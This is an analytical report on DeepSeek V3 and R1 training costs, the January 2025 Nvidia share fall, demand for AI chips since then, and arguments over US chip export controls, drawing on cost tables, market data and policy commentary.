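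The figure for the final run is therefore believable, though DeepSeek reported it itself. Taboga cautions that most of the evidence for DeepSeek's low costs came from the company. Epoch AI looked for signs that DeepSeek had understated its costs and found none.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's wider spending comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the cost of the company's servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Allen, and the German technology news site heise in its article *DeepSeek*, give SemiAnalysis's breakdown: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. DeepSeek could also use 10,000 older A100s, which High-Flyer had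 bought in 2021, before the export controls.

The count was soon misstated. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, Fortune (2025) reported. Amodei said the same in interviews and later corrected it. The error is serious because 50,000 of the banned H100s would have meant smuggling on a very large scale. In SemiAnalysis's count, H100s made up a fifth of the Hopper chips, and three-fifths were the much weaker H20s.

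Even the corrected chip count is weak evidence. Allen says that SemiAnalysis cited anonymous industry sources. Allen, heise and Amodei all took their numbers from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement adds no independent support. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter by a researcher who trains open models, cites estimates ranging from 20,000 to 50,000 A100-equivalent chips. DeepSeek's papers confirm 2,048 H800s and an unstated number of A100s.

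The $1.6 billion estimate depends on the number of chips. For 60,000 chips, it works out to about $27,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. That is reasonable compared with the $30,000 market price Interconnects gives for an H100. Amodei put the cost of 50,000 Hopper chips at around $1 billion. If DeepSeek had only 20,000 chips, the total at the same price per chip would be about $540 million. Patel and colleagues express confidence only that the company's hardware spending over its history exceeded $500 million.

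SemiAnalysis's figure of $944 million for operation is harder to judge. Interconnects puts electricity for a cluster of 10,000 or more large chips at over $10 million a year. At that rate, power for 60,000 chips might cost $60 million or somewhat more a year, so the $944 million must cover several years or large costs other than electricity.

Neither sum is the cost of V3. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips and use them for trading, research, training and serving users. V3's final run used 2,048 of them for less than two months, about 4% of the alleged Hopper stock. The Decoder reports that estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, and the upper end makes sense only if it includes hardware or years of research. At $2 per chip-hour, a $100 million run would have needed about 38,000 chips for 54 days, nearly twice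 the combined number of H100s and H800s in SemiAnalysis's count.

### Experiments and staff

Developers usually test new ideas on many small models and use what works in the full-sized one. Interconnects estimates that DeepSeek's pre-training experiments for V3 took two to four times as much computing as the final run, which would cost $11 million to $22 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. This is an educated guess by someone who does similar work and whose team trained about 1,000 models to settle the post-training method for a model called Tülu 3.

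Denain and Wu had better data, though from other companies. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed what they spent on computing for research and development when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those sums with the estimated cost of training the models each company released:

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
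|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

If V3's final run accounted for a similar share of the model's total computing, that computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because the shares have wide margins of error and each covers about a year of releases, not a single model. Still, it overlaps with the range that Interconnects calculated using a different method.

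The $5.6 million does not include salaries. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek had about 150 employees and reportedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, whose pay could easily exceed $10 million a year, according to Interconnects. *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* (Lyons, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that research staff account for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. Interconnects estimates that running the whole company costs closer to $500 million a year, but says its knowledge of business costs in China is limited.

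A reasonable estimate for the cost of developing V3 is therefore tens of millions of dollars. The chips, staff and earlier models that made it possible cost the company hundreds of millions.

### The $294,000 figure for R1

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 in January 2025. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company had left it out to avoid revealing how many chips it had. DeepSeek published the figure in September, in the supplementary material to the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours, and used another 5,000 GPU-hours to create training examples. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI had earlier estimated about $1 million, assuming much larger batches of answers than DeepSeek used.

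Reuters, in a report that CTV News carried, gave the $294,000 as the cost of training R1 and cited a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost much more than $100 million. Altman was talking about building a foundation model, while DeepSeek's $294,000 covered training R1 from a finished one, V3-Base. Gibney reported that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

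The two figures add up to about $5.9 million for the final runs behind R1, but this total leaves out the same kinds of costs as the V3 figure. DeepSeek first tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100s, and the table does not count those hours. It also leaves out the work of the people who rewrote R1-Zero's answers for R1's training.

Adding reasoning to a strong base model was very cheap, at $294,000 and about 5% of the chip time that V3 had needed. Amodei thought this was temporary because developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning in this way, and spending $1 million instead of $100,000 could still bring huge gains. He expected companies to raise their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

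### Comparisons with American models

Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest comparison because Meta published its GPU-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million hours on H100s, about 11 times V3's total, for a model that performed no better. Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that the two models were trained on nearly the same amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens.

By the same arithmetic, training Llama, a dense model, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 11 times as many as V3, which matches the gap in chip hours. Dividing the operations by Meta's chip hours gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, close to the speed of DeepSeek's H800s. DeepSeek therefore saved chip time through V3's design, not by getting noticeably more work out of each chip, even though it used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

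At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama's training would have cost about $62 million. Taboga cites higher estimates from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field: $170 million for Llama, $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The Llama estimate implies about $5.50 per GPU-hour. Llama's training cost 11 times as much as DeepSeek's at the same hourly rate, but 30 times as much if the $170 million estimate is compared with DeepSeek's $5.6 million. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra also date from 2023, and the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls every year.

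Llama also poorly represents the most efficient American models. Epoch AI notes that even the smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computation as V3 and scored much lower, because it lacked many of V3's improvements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be a fairer comparison. Amodei says it cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Anthropic spent roughly four to nine times as much as DeepSeek. He adds that Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before January 2025 and that it was still ahead of V3 on many tests, especially in practical programming.

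This comparison is the most relevant and the hardest to check. Amodei gave no exact number and did not say which costs he was counting. He had earlier put the usual cost of a model at $100 million, also without saying what that included. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and supports tighter chip controls. Lyons points out that everyone who quotes these costs has an interest in them. American executives who need to raise money benefit from large numbers, which can justify the next investment and discourage rivals, while a self-funded Chinese company with limited access to chips benefits from small numbers because they make its engineers look brilliant.

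| Model | GPU-hours | Cost | Source of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.79 million (H800) | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's hours at $2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million (H100) | $62 million | Meta's hours at $2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million (H100) | $170 million | Stanford AI Index estimate |
| GPT-4 | Not published | $79 million | Stanford AI Index estimate |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Not published | $192 million | Stanford AI Index estimate |
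| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not published | "A few $10M's" | Amodei's statement |

### A cheap run and an expensive frontier

The $5.576 million is a fair estimate of what a team that already had DeepSeek's code, data and knowledge would pay to train V3 again. No other company was in that position in January 2025, and Interconnects expected others to need a few years to match V3 for about $5.5 million.

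Denain and Wu explain that companies that follow the leaders save something because they can read published papers, train on the outputs of better models, or concentrate on what others have shown is possible. If followers need fewer experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their computing budgets. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. Three companies are too few to show how large the saving is.

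Developers at the frontier have to pay for the search themselves, and their budgets have grown since R1. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Another Epoch AI analysis found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

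## The stock market fall of January 2025 and the demand for chips since

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, but investors did not react until Monday, January 27, when Nvidia's shares fell 17%. American exchanges had been open on four days in between, and on one of them, Wednesday the 22nd, AI shares rallied because President Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

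DeepSeek had published its cost figure for V3 in December, a month before the market fell. Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, attributes the delayed reaction to the time that outside analyses and adoption data took to circulate. By Monday, January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, according to the Reuters report *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025). The app's popularity probably led many investors to look at the cost claim for the first time. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of posts on a social network, also dates the peak of public attention to January 27, though that date is based partly on the market fall itself.

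### Which companies fell

Nvidia closed at $118.42, down $24.20. The fall erased $593 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street history. (Bloomberg's figure, published by The Edge Singapore, was $589 billion.) Nvidia also held the previous record, a loss of $279 billion in September 2024. These records partly reflect the company's size, and several smaller companies lost more in percentage terms.

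| Company | Business | Change on January 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data center equipment | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing; a backer of Stargate | −13.8% |
| Alphabet | Search, cloud computing, AI models | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud computing; a backer of OpenAI | −2.1% |
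| Amazon | Retail, cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | Social networks, open AI models | +1.9% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3% |

The heaviest losses fell on companies that supply data centers. Chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI lost a combined total of more than $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025), while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 1.5%. Morningstar's index of American utilities fell 3.6%, according to its *AI stock rout*, far less than Vistra and Constellation, whose shares had risen on hopes of selling power to data centers.

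Companies that buy chips did much better than companies that sell them. Cheaper AI would lower costs for buyers such as Meta. Alphabet and Microsoft would also benefit, but R1 competed with models they sold or had invested in, which may be why their shares fell.

### From cheap training to fewer chips

Investors reasoned that if a developer could train a model close to the frontier for a few million dollars, it would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Nvidia would sell fewer chips, and cloud companies would need fewer data centers and less electricity. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, described these consequences to Reuters on the day of the fall but cautioned that they depended on DeepSeek's claims being true.

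This reasoning had problems even if the claims were true. The $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, and developers also need chips to answer users. R1's answers were very long. Nvidia called R1 "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", which means getting better answers by using more computation on each one, in a statement that day quoted in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point was sound. The reasoning also assumed that people would not use much more AI once it became cheaper.

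Some finance professionals immediately disagreed with the sellers. Gizchina's *NVIDIA Loses $600 Billion as US Reacts to DeepSeek’s Rise* reported that analysts at the investment bank Cantor expected demand for computing to rise and recommended buying Nvidia's shares. Daniel Morgan of Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, also called the fall an overreaction. He argued that DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs, not data centers, but this was wrong because the phone app used a model that ran on servers.

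Investors could have had reason to sell Nvidia's shares even if they expected its sales to keep growing. As Carew and colleagues note, the shares had traded at 56 times the company's earnings, a price that makes sense only if profits grow quickly for years. Suppose investors lowered their forecast of profit growth over the next five years from 30% a year to 25%. The profits they expected at the end of that period would fall by about 18%, enough to justify a drop in the share price of roughly the size that occurred. Later growth in chip sales therefore refutes the prediction that demand would collapse, but not necessarily the prediction that it would grow more slowly.

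### Chip sales and cloud spending after R1

Nvidia's sales grew faster as time went on.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

Nvidia reported that its revenue rose by 86% between the quarters ending in April 2025 and April 2026. For the quarter ending in October 2026, it reported a 103% increase from a year earlier, with data centers accounting for $107.6 billion of the quarter's revenue. American securities regulators have opened an inquiry into the company's accounting, though Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* says the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges.

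The largest cloud companies did not cut their spending either. They and similar operators of very large data centers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the October 2026 quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Tunguz's *There’s not enough AI* (2026) cites Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying the company would spend $220 billion in 2026 and still not have enough capacity to meet demand. Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow to about $130 billion in the following quarter, even assuming it sold no data center computing chips in China.

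### More tokens, and a smaller share for closed American models

Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many companies' models, suggest where some of the demand came from. Taboga compares total weekly usage with usage of the closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US labs (trillion tokens) | Share of the four |
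|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total usage grew about 109-fold in eighteen months. Usage of the four companies' closed models grew nearly fortyfold, but they lost most of their share because the rest of the market grew about 236-fold. Almost all of that loss came in the first half of 2026, a year or more after R1. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter had risen earlier, from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, but was back at 25% by December, after developers took up a cheap closed model from xAI.

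The 23% excludes open models from American companies, including those the four labs released themselves, so it is not the American share of AI use. It also measures tokens rather than spending, and closed models cost more per token. Taboga cites average prices from mid-2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, and assuming all other usage was of open models, the four companies' 23% of tokens in July 2026 would have accounted for about 70% of spending. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as its customers moved to cheaper models.

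OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Most people who use ChatGPT or a company's own subscription never go through it. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating its shares as representative. Some of the 109-fold growth came from new OpenRouter customers, who may have already used AI elsewhere.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and it became the usual reply to investors who feared that Nvidia's sales would fall.

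Suppose a task takes 10 chip-hours and customers pay for 100 tasks a month, which use 1,000 chip-hours. An efficiency gain cuts the chip time per task to one hour, and the price of a task also falls tenfold. If customers now buy 500 tasks a month, they use 500 chip-hours, and demand for chips has halved. If they buy 2,000 tasks, demand has doubled. Demand for chips stays the same only if usage grows as much as efficiency does, in this case tenfold.

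Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. If efficiency improves by a factor of k, the price falls by the same factor and the elasticity is constant, then

$$\text{new chip use} = \text{old chip use} \times k^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

The first outcome in the example corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7 and the second to about 1.3. The paradox occurs only when the elasticity is above 1. It doesn't occur if customers already have nearly all the AI they want, and it may not occur if sellers keep the savings as profit instead of lowering prices, or if a shortage of something else, such as electricity, prevents usage from growing. Even when chip use rises, Nvidia benefits only if customers keep buying its chips at good prices.

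Short-run evidence for the paradox in AI is weak. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity just above 1, using daily price differences between companies that offer the same model. But when one company cuts its price, many of its new customers come from the others, which adds nothing to total use. The elasticity for the whole market is therefore probably lower, and the researchers conclude that the paradox is unlikely to operate in the short run.

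*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, likewise found that overall demand responds little to price, although usage of some very cheap models grew so much that total consumption rose. When OpenAI discounted two of its models for about three weeks in the summer of 2026, daily usage rose 5.6-fold for one and 13.8-fold for the other, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. The share they gained came mostly from other companies' models, so the increases again partly reflect switching.

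Over a longer period people can build new products around cheap AI, so demand should respond more to lower prices. Taboga describes the growth in Nvidia's revenue since R1 as the Jevons paradox in practice. That may be right, but the growth alone doesn't prove it, because models also became more capable and began to do long tasks that use many more tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price developers paid per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant during 2025, even though the price of GPT-4's level of ability had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Developers used much of the saving to buy better models. Better models at the same price probably contributed more than cheaper tokens to the 14-fold growth in total OpenRouter usage that year.

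### The comparison with Kimi K3

Another Chinese release gave Taboga a second case to study. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model near the frontier, on July 16, 2026, and share prices fell almost immediately. Taboga compared closing prices at the start and end of a short window around each fall:

| | R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
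| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount, but this time the largest losses were at two Chinese AI developers rather than at chip companies. Taboga attributes the difference to price. R1 suggested that AI had become much cheaper to produce, which threatened chipmakers. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, roughly half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it wrote long answers, running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less. K3 therefore competed at close to existing prices, and mainly threatened companies that sold similar models and little else. Alibaba, Tencent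 and Xiaomi also develop models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares moved little.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of it. MiniMax and Z.ai didn't sell shares to the public until January 2026, so nobody can know whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. The first window also covers only one day's change in price, from Friday's close to Monday's, while the second covers two.

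Taboga does not claim that either release caused the falls. Both windows were in earnings season, when many companies report their profits. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies for other reasons, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Such events could have deepened the falls or hidden part of a release's effect, so Taboga warns against treating the figures even as an upper limit on how much the models moved share prices.

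A standard event study tries to remove some of this noise. It estimates how a share usually moves with the market and subtracts that expected movement from the actual one:

$$\text{abnormal return} = R_i - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_m)$$

Here R_i is the share's return, R_m is the market's return, and α and β describe their usual relationship. Taboga reports returns without this adjustment, which would remove much of the effect of news that moved the whole market, such as the war, but not the effect of news specific to chip companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses a calendar of major releases by DeepSeek, four American companies and others. Studying many releases makes it less likely that coincidental news explains the result, but an average over all of them can't show how much of Nvidia's fall on one Monday was due to R1.

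### Share prices and national leadership

The day before the fall, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that started the space race. Share prices are a poor guide to a country's lead in AI, because they reflect the profits that investors expect companies to earn, and those profits can shrink while the lead grows. If DeepSeek's methods had halved the number of chips every developer needed, Nvidia would have suffered, but American developers could have used the same published methods on their much larger stocks of chips.

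The pattern of losses on January 27 fits a fear of lower chip sales better than a fear of American decline. If investors had expected Chinese developers to displace American ones, they would have had reason to sell Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet heavily, but they did not. Most of the main competitors were also absent from the stock market, since DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares.

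Prices can also fall because they were too high. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) examines whether the shares of leading AI companies have risen faster than their underlying value can explain. If they had by January 2025, R1 may have triggered a correction that other news would have set off later. Nvidia's shares closed at $125.53 on November 20, 2026, after a steep fall that Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, links to the accounting inquiry. That was only 6% above the close on the day of the DeepSeek fall, although the company's quarterly revenue was more than two and a half times its level in the spring of 2025.

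## Whether cheaper training weakens or strengthens the case for chip controls

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares were guessing how many chips companies would buy. In Washington, people responded to the same news by asking whether chips were still worth withholding from China. Think tanks and the head of one of DeepSeek's American competitors published the first answers within days. Several of these writers had taken a side on chip controls before R1 came out.

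### The case against the controls

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published by the Washington think tank Brookings two days after the market fall, argued that American engineers had so much computing power that they felt little pressure to use it well. Chinese engineers could not improve their models by buying more computing power, so they looked for cheaper ways to train them. Brookings argued that the controls had created this scarcity and that "scarcity fosters innovation." It also expected China to make leading chips of its own eventually. China would then have both the chips and the methods for using them efficiently, so the controls would have slowed it for some years but left it stronger afterwards.

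Brookings also repeated the older objections that a black market supplies restricted chips and that a Chinese company can use chips in another country over a network without importing them. It recommended outpacing China through investment at home and light regulation.

Brookings disclosed that it receives money from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and said that no donation influenced the piece. Some of these companies rent out computing power around the world, and export rules limit where they can put their chips. But they also compete with Chinese developers, so it isn't obvious which policy would suit them best.

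The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment*, written within two months of R1's release, accepts that the controls made it hard for China to build large models. But it argues that they also led Chinese companies, which might otherwise have copied the American approach of enormous investment, to learn to make cheap models that run on modest hardware. Such models spread easily, and Chinese internet services, carmakers, schools and government offices had already adopted DeepSeek's. The article argues that a country that uses good AI everywhere may gain more than a country that has the best AI, and that the United States has no clear advantage in spreading its use.

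This argument concerns share of use, which chip controls affect only indirectly. It is weaker on hardware, because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have the same processing power as the H100. R1 can run on weaker Chinese chips, but serving a whole economy takes a great many of them, so a chip shortage also slows adoption.

### Amodei's estimate of what V3 should have cost

Amodei gave the most detailed argument on either side. He had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1 appeared, and as Anthropic's chief executive he had a commercial reason to want Chinese competitors short of chips.

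Amodei's argument starts from a curve in which a model's performance rises fairly predictably with spending on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware shift the whole curve, so the same score costs less. Companies often find efficiency gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. Amodei guessed that together these gains cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year.

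Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before V3, so an equally good model should have been three to four times cheaper to train by then. Amodei put V3 about a factor of two behind Sonnet on the curve, meaning that a model of V3's quality should cost half as much as one of Sonnet's quality. Together, the two factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper than its American predecessors without any breakthrough. By his rough figure for Sonnet's cost, V3 was about four to nine times cheaper, which is close to the trend.

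CSIS reached the same conclusion and said the surprise was that DeepSeek is Chinese. American companies had led earlier cost reductions and had already found some of DeepSeek's methods without publishing them. Amodei agreed that a Chinese company had never before been the first to show the expected saving, and called this geopolitically significant.

However, both of Amodei's factors are his own judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. If costs fell threefold a year and V3 fully matched Sonnet, the expected saving would be only two- to threefold, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend comfortably.

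The rest of Amodei's argument doesn't depend on whether V3 was exactly on trend. He expected developers to spend any savings on stronger models, because a more intelligent model is worth so much more. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected American companies to have those chips. If China had them too, both countries would have such systems, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such systems for a time, and they could perhaps make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

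Amodei therefore did not think that DeepSeek's chips showed the controls had failed. Officials never designed the controls to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, which he valued at about $1 billion. Trade on that scale can be hidden, but $10 billion or $100 billion is much harder to hide. At the same price, a million chips would cost $20 billion.

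Past smuggling is a poor guide to how many chips would get through tight controls, though. CSIS cites reporting that Chinese buyers had almost no reason to smuggle chips on a large scale while they could legally buy A800s and H800s. The essay also says little about chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which they can use without smuggling.

A commenter in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong forum discussion, raised another objection, that China and others could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately, no matter how few chips they had. The commenter also gave the best reply, that a thief would still need enough computing power to run many copies. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* was more hostile, and summarized the choice as all-powerful AI owned by Americans or all-powerful AI owned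 by China.

### The access effect and the performance effect

About fourteen months before this argument, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had described why cheaper training can help both the country that is behind and the country that is ahead. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on computing:

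$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

The function f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The drop put the task within reach of hobbyists, while companies that could spend $1,000 or more moved on to harder tasks.

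Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing power and a follower has 10, and some capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, takes 40 units with current methods. Multiplying each side's computing power by its gain in efficiency gives its effective compute:

| Change | Follower | Leader | Leader's advantage | Does the follower reach 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 10 times | No |
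| Both become four times as efficient | 40 | 400 | 10 times | Yes |
| Only the follower becomes four times as efficient | 40 | 100 | 2.5 times | Yes |
| Only the leader becomes four times as efficient | 10 | 400 | 40 times | No |
| Both become four times as efficient, and controls halve the follower's chips | 20 | 400 | 20 times | No |

When cheaper training helps both sides equally, the follower gains a capability it lacked and the leader stays just as far ahead. Brookings and Amodei could both cite that outcome, and which of them is right depends on what the controls are for. Equal gains don't hurt the leader if the aim is to stay ahead in commerce or war, where the result depends on the gap between the two sides. But efficiency gains eventually defeat the aim of keeping China from ever having a particular dangerous capability. BIS gave reasons of both kinds in the AI Diffusion Framework.

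Chip controls can only delay a follower from reaching a given level of capability, and the delay is shorter when efficiency improves faster. If controls halve the follower's chips, efficiency has to double once more before it can reach that level. At Amodei's estimate of a fourfold improvement each year, that takes six months.

*DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts this, although the think tank wanted tighter controls. It expected models as capable as those at the 2024 frontier to spread whatever Washington did, and advised governments to prepare defenses against them. Pilz and colleagues likewise see the period after a leader discovers a dangerous capability, and before others acquire it, as time to build defenses, perhaps with the leader's better models.

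The think tank also argued that if Henry Ford had found a way to make his cars go ten times as far on the same fuel, oil reserves would have become more valuable. This is the Jevons paradox again, and it holds only if drivers want to go more than ten times as far. Likewise, the argument applies to AI chips only if developers and governments still want much more capability than they have.

### When the leader loses its advantage

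A leader's advantage can become less useful even if its ratio of computing power to a follower's stays the same. In Amodei's illustration, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points on coding tasks. A leader that spends $100 million scores 60%, and a follower that spends $10 million scores 40%. A fourfold efficiency gain adds about 12 points to both, for scores of 72% and 52%. A hundredfold gain would instead bring the leader to 100% and the follower to 80%. The leader couldn't score any higher after that, so another tenfold gain would make the two equal.

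Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and their example is software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. The leader keeps an advantage only by moving to harder tasks that are worth doing. Diminishing returns can have a similar effect without a definite ceiling. But where two sides compete directly, as in securities trading, even a very small performance advantage can decide the result.

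Efficiency gains may also benefit only one side. In a July 2024 interview, translated in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race* from the newsletter ChinaTalk, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, a factor of two for model design and training methods and another factor of two for data. If he was right, part of DeepSeek's achievement with V3 was closing an efficiency gap that held China back. That narrows the lead substantially, as in the table's third row, but a follower can do it only once. After catching up on methods, it needs either more chips or better ideas than the leader has.

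Efficiency gains can also favor the leader. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can apply them to their larger stocks of chips. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that leading developers had largely stopped publishing their own methods, and this is still true. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

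Some improvements also work better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, the design V3 uses, saves a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and a factor of 4 in one that is 100,000 times larger. A follower with few chips gets less from such a method even if it knows every detail.

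Pilz and colleagues begin their model by assuming that developers can use only the AI systems they train themselves. They note that developers can also get systems through published weights, paid access or theft. DeepSeek published R1's weights, for example, so anyone could download them without owning enough chips to train a model.

### Did the controls make DeepSeek efficient?

DeepSeek certainly developed some methods because of the controls. Its workarounds for slow links between chips are the clearest example, but they only brought V3's chips up to an ordinary speed. V3 needed much less chip time than Llama 3.1 405B because of its mixture-of-experts design, which goes back to American work on machine translation from before the controls.

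Liang's account of multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for saving memory, doesn't suggest that it arose from necessity either. A young researcher who had been summarizing how attention mechanisms had evolved thought of designing an alternative, and a team spent months making it work. But Liang also said that DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models from limited resources. A general shortage of chips may therefore have encouraged the research even if no particular export rule did.

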